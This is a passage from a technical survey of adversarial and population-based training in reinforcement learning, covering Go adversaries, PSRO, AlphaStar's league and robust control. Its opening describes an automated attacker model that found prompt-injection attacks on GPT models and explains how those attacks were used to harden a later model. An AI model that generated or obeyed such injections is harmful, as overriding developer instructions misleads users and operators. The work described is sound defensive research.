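With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones with different strengths, made the attacks more varied because the attacker looked for each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Training the attacker against a fixed defender also produced narrower attacks, which worked less well on unfamiliar models.

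On scenarios it had not trained on, the finished attacker found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026).

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes in the conversation and tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest benchmark for these attacks, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and its general abilities did not decline.

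In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some collections of tasks, and the whole area of programming agents, out of its training against attacks, then tested it on them. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors. When the researchers reran a collection of attacks written by people, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.

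These results are better than those for Go, and they cover attacks and tasks that were absent from training. They do not show that new attacks are running out, and OpenAI reports that it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up self-play.

In a repeat of the scenarios used to compare GPT-Red with people, fewer than 4% of attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, even though GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the defended programs also did well against the adversaries they had prepared for, but lost once the researchers trained new ones against them. The equivalent test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6.

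## Training with populations of opponents and partners

A single adversary tends to settle on one kind of attack, and an agent that trains against it may learn to stop only that attack. Training against a population of opponents exposes more of the agent's weaknesses. Similarly, in cooperative tasks, an agent that has trained with many partners may work better with a new one.

### Two kinds of population-based training

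The name "population-based training" refers to two things. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues gave it to a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that a designer would otherwise choose by hand. The method trains many networks in parallel with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the worst networks with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings.

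This copying can remove variety. Suppose five of ten agents have learned to go left around a building and five to go right, and the left route scores 1% more. If the two worst agents copy the two best after each round, the number going right falls from five to three, then one, then zero, so the population ends up with better settings but only one route.

An agent can train against a population of opponents, or with a population of partners, to benefit from their variety. Jaderberg and colleagues did both in 2019 to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team video game. Czempin and Gleave adapted the approach as a defence against adversarial policies, using opponents that differed only in their random starting weights.

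### Response oracles in rock-paper-scissors

Self-play can cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back, because each new policy only has to beat the latest one.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the algorithm mentioned earlier in connection with diversity measures, keeps the old policies. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek set out its steps in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026):

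1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the policies, typically a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may use only these policies.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture, usually by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players can share one population. If it contains only rock, the payoff table has a single entry, 0. Once paper is added, paper scores 1 against rock and 0 against itself, while rock scores 0 against itself and −1 against paper. Paper scores higher than rock against both strategies, so at equilibrium both players always choose paper.

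| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Gain from best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Even mix | None better | 0 |

The first two rounds are the same as in self-play. In the third, self-play would respond to scissors alone and return to rock. PSRO still has rock and paper in its table, so it finds the even mix of all three moves and stops.

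If the game includes the extra move from the earlier example, which beats each of the others by 0.4, the algorithm needs a fourth round. The extra move is the best response to the even mix, and once it joins the population, the equilibrium strategy is to play it every time. The final policy therefore uses only one of the four moves in the population.

PSRO differs from some older methods in its choice of mixture. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe self-play as giving all the weight to the latest policy. Fictitious play weights every past policy equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the past policies are rock and paper, the best response to an equal mixture is paper again, which gains ½ on average, while scissors gains nothing. Fictitious play therefore adds a second paper before scissors becomes equally good. It converges to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the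 other's loss, but it can waste many rounds.

PSRO can be slow too. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture using only the payoffs between policies already in the population, there are games in which PSRO either fails to find an equilibrium or has to add every available policy first. In a game with 100 policies, that takes at least 99 rounds. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single policy, and a rule with access to the whole game's payoffs could reach it in three rounds.

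Each round also takes a lot of computation, because every player has to train a separate best response. Bighashdel and colleagues tried training all the players' responses on one shared set of games, in which everyone followed the current mixture. These games contained few examples of moves that the mixture avoided, even though the best response might need them. In Leduc poker, which uses only six cards, this version stopped improving while ordinary PSRO kept improving.

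The researchers then had each player follow its partly trained best response half the time while collecting data. The result was close to that of ordinary PSRO, with half as many training episodes. They also proved that mixing in other behaviour with probability *δ* adds at most 2*Rδ* to what a player could gain by changing policy, where *R* is the range of the payoffs. At *δ* = ½, the setting that worked best, this limit equals the whole range, so the bound is uninformative.

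### What a diversity term adds

A best response may resemble policies that the population already has. Many versions of PSRO therefore choose the new policy to maximise

score against the mixture + *λ* × diversity,

where *λ* sets how much difference is worth. With *λ* at 0, this is ordinary PSRO. Yao and colleagues found that the best value was usually above 0 but varied from game to game.

Early results favoured adding a diversity term. In tests on tens of games, Perez Nieves and colleagues (2021) report exploitability at least as low as that of earlier PSRO methods, and lower in most games. In the Goofspiel tests described earlier, the method of Yao and colleagues won between 57.8% of games (against ordinary PSRO) and 64.2% (against a version that rewards effective diversity). They also warn that rewarding unusual scores can teach a policy to lose on purpose.

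The later comparison by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable. The table gives their estimates of population exploitability on the larger version of Goofspiel at the end of training, with the same amount of play for every method. The AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics rules base the mixture on a simulated evolutionary process. The method in the last column uses a single network for the whole population, so learning one policy can help with the others.

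| Rule for choosing the mixture | Ordinary PSRO | With diversity term | With shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |

The diversity term did not help when the rule was a Nash equilibrium, the standard choice. Sharing a network lowered exploitability under all four rules without rewarding diversity.

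The method that did best, with a final figure of 0.046, uses variety in another way. It trains several candidate policies against different mixtures, many of them random. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the population would be with that policy added. It then keeps the best candidate, along with the opponent it trained to make the estimate. The algorithm needed both a varied set of candidates and a good way to choose between them. In smaller games, performance fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues generated only one candidate, or generated several but picked one at random.

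### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is too large for anyone to compute exact best responses. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game, which learned in a league of agents that exploited one another's weaknesses.

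The league had 12 agents in training at any time, along with frozen copies of their earlier versions:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat everyone. They were the agents that later played humans.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents, to find their current weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find strategies that no member could beat.

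A frozen copy of an exploiter joined the league once the exploiter beat all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when it reached its time limit. Main exploiters then returned to their starting policy, and league exploiters did so with 25% probability. Restarting encouraged them to find new strategies. The exploiters did not have to be robust themselves, because a strategy that beat only the main agent still gave that agent useful practice. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

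Main agents spent 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and earlier main exploiters. To choose past opponents, the league gave each one a weight of

(1 − *x*)^*p*,

where *x* is the agent's win rate against that opponent and *p* sets how strongly to favour difficult ones. Exploiters and struggling main agents could use *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows the resulting shares for three opponents when *p* is 2.

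| Agent's win rate | Share of games, favouring difficult opponents | Share of games, favouring equal opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, meeting equal numbers of all three kinds of player gave an agent no reason to mix its moves. Favouring difficult opponents solves this problem. If ties count as half a win, these weights make an agent that always throws rock meet paper in 80% of games and rock in the other 20%. Its average score falls to −0.8, and only the even mix still averages 0.

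Human games added another kind of variety. Each agent started from a policy that imitated human players, and a KL penalty kept it close to that policy. Main agents also sometimes received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player built the first 20 buildings and units. Without this help, an agent that fights well on the ground has little reason to try aircraft, because it will lose at first.

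### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting with one map and one race. The table gives the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and each league's relative population performance, the expected result when two whole leagues play each other using their equilibrium mixtures.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
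|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the researchers' rating model, the 284-point gain means an agent from the full league would win about 76% of games against one trained without exploiters. The league as a whole improved even more.

An agent trained by self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from combining self-play with past opponents. However, its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the combination. Training only against past opponents, and more often against the difficult ones, gave a rating of 1,273. Self-play made learning fast, and training against past opponents kept the agent from forgetting how to beat old strategies.

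Human data made the largest difference. An agent trained without it had a rating of 149, while one trained only to imitate humans reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. The penalty raised the rating more than either kind of exploiter did. These tests changed one part at a time, so they do not measure how the parts interact.

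The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. Among the league's agents for one race, the researchers counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Despite the many cycles in the league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### Were the main agents robust, or the exploiters weak?

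The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. The main agents' improving results against separately trained opponents supported this interpretation. But AlphaStar played humans anonymously, so they could not study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking from these matches does not directly measure how exploitable the agents were under repeated play.

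Huang, Wu and colleagues offer another explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. When they rebuilt the league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses, perhaps because beating a strong agent requires a long and precise strategy that free exploration rarely discovers. Recordings of AlphaStar's own games also show Grandmaster players beating it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack using defensive buildings near the opponent's base. Similarly, in the Go experiments, adversaries that had settled on mediocre attacks made their victims look robust.

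Huang and colleagues therefore assigned strategies to some exploiters. One group started from the latest main agent and refined a strategy that already worked well for that agent. Another started from the human-imitating policy and practised strategies that the main agent had trouble carrying out. This makes the league more varied without relying on each exploiter to find a new strategy on its own.

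The resulting agent won 35 of 65 games against four professional players. Three of them played it 20 times each, which gave them a chance to adapt. Such repeated play is a harder test than anonymous matches, but the result does not isolate the effect of the new exploiters, because the agent was also trained to infer the opponent's strategy and rewarded for scouting.

### A smaller league that lost its variety

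AlphaStar's training used far more computing power than most researchers have. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the league on a smaller scale in *TStarBot-X*. They trained agents to play only one race, the Zerg, and AlphaStar's whole league processed game data about 50 times as fast as theirs.

They first copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days the whole league relied mainly on the same five unit types, and other units were gradually disappearing. An earlier 20-day run with a different network ended in much the same way.

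Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the exploiters' short training periods. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the imitation policy and still catch up with the main agent. On the smaller budget, a full-length training period would have taken more than ten days. With less time, most new exploiters remained too weak to compete, so having many agents in the league did not help.

The researchers made three changes to the exploiters:

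- Some started from one of six policies, each trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- Others continued from the past exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent, instead of starting again.
- A third group continued from past exploiters that won 20% to 50% of their games against the main agent, and so were slightly weaker than it but still a challenge.

With the same computing power, this league used a much wider range of units and buildings. After 33 days, its main agent changed its army to suit the opponent, for example by producing many anti-aircraft units against flying ones. It lost only one game to three ranked human players, who played several games in a row and adapted between games. However, the comparison between the two leagues counted units, so it does not show how much harder the main agent had become to exploit.

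More variety may not be necessary in this version of the game. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's recorded games and found that its Zerg agent used the same few units in every match against another Zerg player. They also dropped league exploiters from their design because they suspected that the same number of extra games against past main agents would work as well, but they did not test this.

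Training against strong exploiters could also give the main agent bad habits. At one stage, an exploiter often blocked the entrance to its own base and then attacked with aircraft. The main agent began building anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a blocked entrance, even with no sign of aircraft. This was sensible against that exploiter but wasted resources against opponents who blocked the entrance for other reasons.

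### How many opponents are enough

League experiments change many things at once. Czempin and Gleave used a much simpler design to test whether the number of opponents matters. One agent, the protagonist, trained against *n* opponents with the same kind of network and the same objective. Training alternated between updating the opponents and updating the protagonist. Every agent trained for 25 million timesteps, so the total number of timesteps was *n* + 1 times that of self-play. They then trained new adversaries against the finished protagonist for up to 50 million timesteps.

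The experiments used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to start beating an agent trained by self-play. They generally needed more as the training population grew from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 opponents, though the results were noisy and the gains became smaller. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as long as they did against self-play agents.

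Training 81 agents for 25 million timesteps each takes about 2 billion timesteps in total, and this protection added fewer than 15 million to the attack. The defender therefore needed at least 130 extra timesteps for each one it added to the attack. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the defender has a lot of computing power and can limit how often outsiders play against the agent.

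The advantage also disappeared when the attackers trained for longer. They eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, whereas their results against self-play agents got worse after 20 million timesteps. Some self-play agents were naturally robust and others were not, so a designer who trained only one could not count on it being robust. The researchers suspect that training an adversary against self-play agents is less stable, in which case the later results may reflect problems with the attack more than the strength of the defence.

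In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target. An aggressor must infer the target from the defender's movements, reach it and keep the defender away. Czempin and Gleave found no successful attack on the basic game, so they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the score. An adversary playing the defender could then exploit the aggressor, and earned almost twice the normal return against self-play agents.

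Training the aggressor against just two defenders prevented most of this. Adversaries then needed at least as many timesteps as their victim had trained for, and even with twice as many, their attacks were weak. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 worked no better than 2. The researchers suggest this is because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag has many variations. The messages may also explain the result, since two defenders who use messages differently could be enough to teach the aggressor to ignore them.

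If the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, the defence might still be practical in a complex environment with few sensible ways to play. If it grows with the number of possible situations, the defence would soon become impractical. Czempin and Gleave leave open which is the case, and ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were trained to be as different from one another as possible.

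### Practising with varied partners

An agent can fail at a cooperative task just because its partner doesn't behave as it expects. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they collide. Two robots that train together will settle on one of these conventions and always pass each other. But either of them will collide with a robot from another pair that settled on the other convention.

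Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with Fictitious Co-Play, introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The method first trains a set of partners by self-play from different random starting points and saves frozen copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training. It then trains a new agent to cooperate with all the copies. The random starting points produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier copies give the agent practice with less skilful partners.

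The method was tested in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. The resulting agents scored higher with both unfamiliar artificial partners and people than agents trained by self-play, by ordinary population training or with a model of human play. The human players also preferred them as partners. Keeping the earlier copies was important to this result, so variation in skill mattered as well as variation in convention.

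Training with varied partners helps most when the agent can recognise their differences and respond to them. If 60% of robots in the corridor keep left and the agent has to choose before seeing its partner move, it does best by keeping left, and passes 60% of the time. An agent that can watch its partner's first step and copy the convention can pass every time.

Training from different random starting points may not produce enough variety in conventions, but rewarding difference directly can also fail to produce useful variety. One approach trains a new team to score well with its own members and badly with an existing team. The new team can satisfy both aims by learning a secret signal and playing badly on purpose with anyone who doesn't give it. Its strategy may otherwise be almost the same as the existing team's, and practising with such partners teaches an agent little about cooperating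 with people.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ADVERSITY, a method designed to avoid this. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited number of hints. ADVERSITY uses a learning method that discourages arbitrary private signals, and it uses imagined next moves to push each new policy away from an existing one. It produced skilful agents with distinct styles of play that did not depend on sabotage. These agents are useful as training or test partners, but training an agent with varied partners does not by itself show that it will cooperate well with people.

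### Teams whose members behave differently

Variety within a team may also help it withstand disruption, as the earlier experiment with two robots joined by a rod suggested. *The Impact of Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) found that teams with varied behaviour learned skills for dealing with a recurring disruption and retained them between occurrences.

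Whether different roles help depends on the kind of disruption. Suppose a team of four robots needs one to carry objects and another to scout ahead, and each robot has an independent 10% chance of breaking down. If two robots can only carry and two can only scout, the team works 98.0% of the time. If every robot can do either job, any two working robots are enough, and the team works 99.6% of the time. Specialising might help these robots cope with wind or faulty sensors, but it makes it harder for the others to take over when one breaks down.

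## How the methods compare on robustness and generalisation

Two papers from 2026 measure how exploitable trained agents are at Goofspiel with 13 cards. The best population in the study by Zhang and colleagues had an exploitability of 0.046. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents an algorithm that learns a model of the game, reports 0.684 for magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a form of regularised self-play. These scores are not directly comparable, because 0.046 is for the best mixture of everything in the population, 0.684 is for a single pair of policies, and the two teams searched for best responses in different ways. Most results on diversity and robustness differ at least this much in how researchers obtained them.

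### What each test can show

A policy's average result across test conditions predicts its performance in use only if those conditions are about as common in use as in the test. Its worst result shows whether it fails under any tested condition, but not whether it would fail under others.

Fixed test conditions are easy to repeat and the same for every method. They are suitable for testing whether a robot can cope with worn joints or wet floors, but they cannot show that an agent is hard to exploit. To test that, researchers have to train an attacker against the finished agent. Even then, an attack can fail just because the attacker is weak, as the Go experiments showed.

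To guard against weak attackers, *NashDreamer* trains ten and reports the most successful. Averaging over the ten gives lower figures but almost the same ranking of methods. The paper also marks any result in which the attacker did worse than the policy's usual opponent, because this is a clear sign that the attacker needed more training.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, trained by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so superhuman play in a game of this kind does not always require a league like AlphaStar's. However, matches show only who beats whom, and a trained attacker could practise for far longer than the 256 games one of the players had to find a weakness.

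A fair comparison also needs to give every method the same number of environment steps or the same computing time. Equal environment steps make sense when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot, but they favour methods that do a lot of computation between steps. Equal computing time avoids this, but makes the result depend on the hardware and on how efficiently each method is implemented. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports both comparisons because its methods train so differently. Zhang and colleagues use environment steps, including those spent on evaluating candidate policies.

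### Random conditions, one adversary or several

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, by Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, contains one of the most direct comparisons. They used the same simulated robots to test plain training, domain randomisation, and training against one or more adversaries.

They illustrate the weakness of a single adversary with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the adversary always acts the same way in the same situation, the robot learns where the wind will come from and leans against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall over.

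A random adversary helps little. In tasks like this, it usually draws its actions from a normal distribution. If the spread is small, the robot can still predict the wind, and if it is large, the gusts cancel out over time. Neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

Suppose the wind pushes with a force of 1 and the robot pushes back equally hard. The forces cancel, but if the wind stops, the robot is left with an unbalanced force of 1, and if the wind reverses, the unbalanced force is 2. Now suppose there are two adversaries, one pushing in each direction, and the robot does not know which it will meet. If it can withstand a force of 1 but not 2, its best choice is to walk upright.

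The method, which the researchers call RAP, looks for the agent policy *π* that maximises

(1/*n*) Σ *J*(*π*, *νᵢ*),

where *J* is the agent's expected total reward and each of the *n* adversaries chooses its own policy *νᵢ* to make *J* as low as possible. Training works as follows:

1. The program creates *n* adversaries with different random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, it picks one adversary at random. The adversary adds up to 0.25 in either direction to each of the agent's motor commands, which range from −1 to 1.
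3. After a batch of 100,000 steps, it updates the agent on every episode. It updates each adversary only on the episodes in which that adversary played, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for 700 batches.

Nothing rewards the adversaries for being different. But once the agent can cancel one adversary's pushes, another can gain by pushing in a new direction.

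Vinitsky and colleagues chose the training settings using a validation set of robots with different masses and frictions, rather than the agent's score against its own adversaries, because a high score there might only mean that the adversaries were weak. They then tested each method on eight further set-ups, in which some surfaces had high friction and others low. The table gives the average score over these eight held-out tests and ten training runs.

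| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries worked clearly better than training against one on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, but on Ant the number of adversaries made almost no difference. Domain randomisation performed best on two of the three robots and worst on the other.

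On Hopper, domain randomisation and training with three adversaries give similar average scores but very different worst cases. The agent trained with three adversaries scored more than 2,000 on five of the tests but only about 600 on the other three, while the one trained with domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. A designer who cares about the worst case would choose domain randomisation, even though the other agent did better on most of the tests.

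Training with a single adversary did slightly worse than plain training on Hopper's validation set, which conflicts with the earlier success of Pinto and colleagues. The researchers suspect the results differ because Pinto and colleagues chose by hand which parts of the body the adversary could push.

### Swapping adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between agents from different training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three did well against both their own and other runs' adversaries. They also did better on changed robots, which suggests that they were more robust, and that their results in the swap weren't just due to weaker adversaries.

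This test takes almost no extra work because the adversaries already exist. It is easier to pass than a test against a new attacker trained against the agent, since none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the agent it faced. Passing is therefore only moderate evidence of robustness, though failing is strong evidence of a weakness.

### Why domain randomisation failed on Half-Cheetah

On Half-Cheetah's validation set, domain randomisation averaged 3,864, compared with 5,659 for plain training, even though training on the same ranges of mass and friction used for validation should have given it an advantage. It did much better than plain training at low friction, but its losses elsewhere outweighed that gain.

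The researchers suggest that the agent gave up performance in some conditions to raise its average over all of them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain policy had a higher average over the same conditions. Training failed to find a better policy, and the researchers accept that optimisation difficulties were part of the cause.

The friction range was 0.1–0.9 times the robot's normal friction, so it excluded the normal value. When the researchers changed the range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The method's ranking therefore depended on a choice that a designer could easily get wrong. The adversaries did not need a friction range, but someone still had to decide how hard they could push.

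### More adversaries with the same experience

On Hopper, the held-out score rose as the number of adversaries grew to three, then generally declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. The total number of steps per batch stayed the same, so each adversary took part in about 33,000 steps when there were three, but only about 9,000 when there were eleven. The agent may have learned to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but the experiment did not confirm this.

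In Laser Tag, by contrast, robustness generally improved up to 80 opponents, because each new opponent added training time. A population may therefore help when the designer can increase the total amount of training, but may do harm when a fixed amount of experience is split among too many opponents.

### Later tests of randomised training

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports a problem similar to the one with Half-Cheetah's friction range. It compares several learning algorithms without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. Narrow ranges often gave better results than no randomisation, but widening them further could reduce the gain. In one set of tests, even though the two widest ranges overlapped with the test conditions, they did not consistently beat the narrower ones.

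Randomisation can also help with problems that never occurred in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools. It compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether their training included altered conditions. Randomisation reduced the performance lost to errors that arose while tools were running by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%, although the model had never met such errors in training. *AgentRobustBench* attributes this to the model retrying more persistently, which is useful after many kinds of failure. Randomisation made no difference when the model had to choose between tools with the same name.

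Training can also combine random conditions with an adversary. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, more often sample the simulated dynamics on which the current policy performs poorly, and train an adversarial network to steer episodes, within a fixed limit, towards bad outcomes. The combination outperformed other robust methods, including on dynamics outside the training range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes the caution of such worst-case methods as useful when the conditions of use are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and wasteful otherwise.

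### Regularised self-play against populations

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested whether standard algorithms with enough regularisation would do as well as special methods for games with hidden information, such as populations built from best responses. Many researchers had assumed that these games needed such methods because ordinary self-play can cycle.

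One of these algorithms was MMD. At each step it chooses the policy *π* that maximises

E[*q*(*a*)] − *α* KL(*π* ‖ *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π* ‖ *πₜ*),

where *q*(*a*) is the value of an action, *ρ* is the reference policy and *πₜ* is the current policy. If *ρ* is an even mix of all actions, the *α* term acts as an entropy bonus. The *η* term keeps each change small. PPO and a related algorithm, PPG, have their own versions of both parts.

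The researchers compared these three with PSRO, with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which responds to the average of past policies, and with two other specialised methods, including R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. The five test games were Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has millions of situations that a player can tell apart, but the researchers wrote a program that finds the exact best response in under two minutes. The results therefore did not depend on how well an attacker was trained. On their scale, an exploitability of 1 means losing every game to a perfect opponent.

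The experiments tested 50 combinations of training settings for each algorithm and game, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. The best five combinations then got ten new runs each. None of the specialised methods outperformed the standard ones in these 7,000 runs. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games, while PSRO mostly did badly. In one version of Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings gave an exploitability of 1, and only about a tenth got below 0.75. MMD's exploitability in the same game was around 0.20, although that figure is only a lower bound from a trained attacker.

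PSRO did sometimes find an equilibrium in the other version of Hex, possibly because the first player there has a deterministic strategy that always wins and so does not need to mix policies.

The amount of regularisation mattered a lot. The best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. PPO may have performed poorly in earlier comparisons only because its entropy bonus was too small.

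Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their games are similar, they tested only the original PSRO and not its many later variants, and all the algorithms seemed likely to improve with more training. Their PSRO also learned its best responses with deep Q-learning, while the winning methods were PPO and its relatives, so part of PSRO's weaker performance might have come from its learning algorithm.

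### Replies and remaining gaps

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *NashPG* by training the best responses in PSRO and NFSP with PPO. They also matched the training budgets as far as possible. The population methods still often converged more slowly than NashPG, which uses a KL penalty towards an earlier version of its own policy. In some games, the population methods never caught up with the regularised methods.

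The learning algorithm did matter for R-NaD. When Yu and colleagues replaced its update rule with PPO, its results came much closer to NashPG's in the larger games, though the change sometimes made them worse in the smallest ones. They proved that an idealised version of NashPG converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the practical version has no such guarantee.

A population can still have the advantage when an equilibrium mixes many actions. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* found that PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the paper's own regularised method in one game with continuous actions. PSRO adds a normal distribution to its mixture in every round, so it eventually mixes more strategies than the regularised method can.

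Zhang and colleagues published an improved population method in 2026 but compared it only with other population methods, and neither study of regularised self-play tested it. It is therefore unclear whether choosing new policies more carefully would be enough to close the gap between population methods and regularised self-play.

Some recent reductions in exploitability have little to do with diversity. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the noise in PPO's estimates of how good each action is. This lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD in three large games. Those tuned versions also did better than the ones in the 2025 comparison. A method that adds diversity may therefore seem better than its competitors only because it was better tuned.

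### When the entropy bonus rewards useless moves

In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters in games that an entropy bonus pulls agents towards bad actions. They added a forfeit option, which is never worth taking, to rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. Their method and the entropy bonus ended up about equally exploitable without the forfeit option, but their method was less exploitable once it was added.

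EMAgnet replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a running average of the agent's own past network weights. As the agent stops forfeiting, the average stops too, but it still reflects some of the useful moves the agent has recently tried. EMAgnet's advantage over the entropy bonus grew when players had to cross a grid to select a move and forfeited if they did not arrive in time. EMAgnet converged within 2 million steps, while an agent with a gradually shrinking entropy bonus made no progress for about 7 million steps.

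A later experiment shows why the choice of test matters. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used a simple fighting game to compare EMAgnet, which they had helped to develop, with two versions of PPO and a population method. The population method chooses past versions of the agent as opponents, much as AlphaStar's league does.

Direct matches alone would have been a misleading measure of robustness. EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO in these matches, but when the researchers trained new attackers against the finished agents, the attackers did best against EMAgnet. The population method beat every other method in direct matches but was not significantly harder to exploit than PPO.

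These results come from five training runs per method with only rough tuning, so they do not establish a general ranking. Regularisation may also have a drawback in this game. The directional special attack requires the player to hold a button for 15 consecutive steps, which a random player would do only about 0.001% of the time. Almost none of the agents learned to use it, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that a stronger entropy bonus could make it even harder to learn.

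### The methods side by side

None of these comparisons covers every method, so the table lists the methods' properties without ranking them. The guarantees hold for idealised training, but not for neural networks given limited training.

| Method | What it varies | Guarantee, if any | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Environment settings | None for the worst case | A simulator, well-chosen ranges and often slower learning | A badly chosen range can do worse than plain training |
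| Regret-based environment design | Environments, chosen for difficulty | Smallest worst-case regret at a suitable equilibrium | A second agent and an adversary | Training may not reach that equilibrium |
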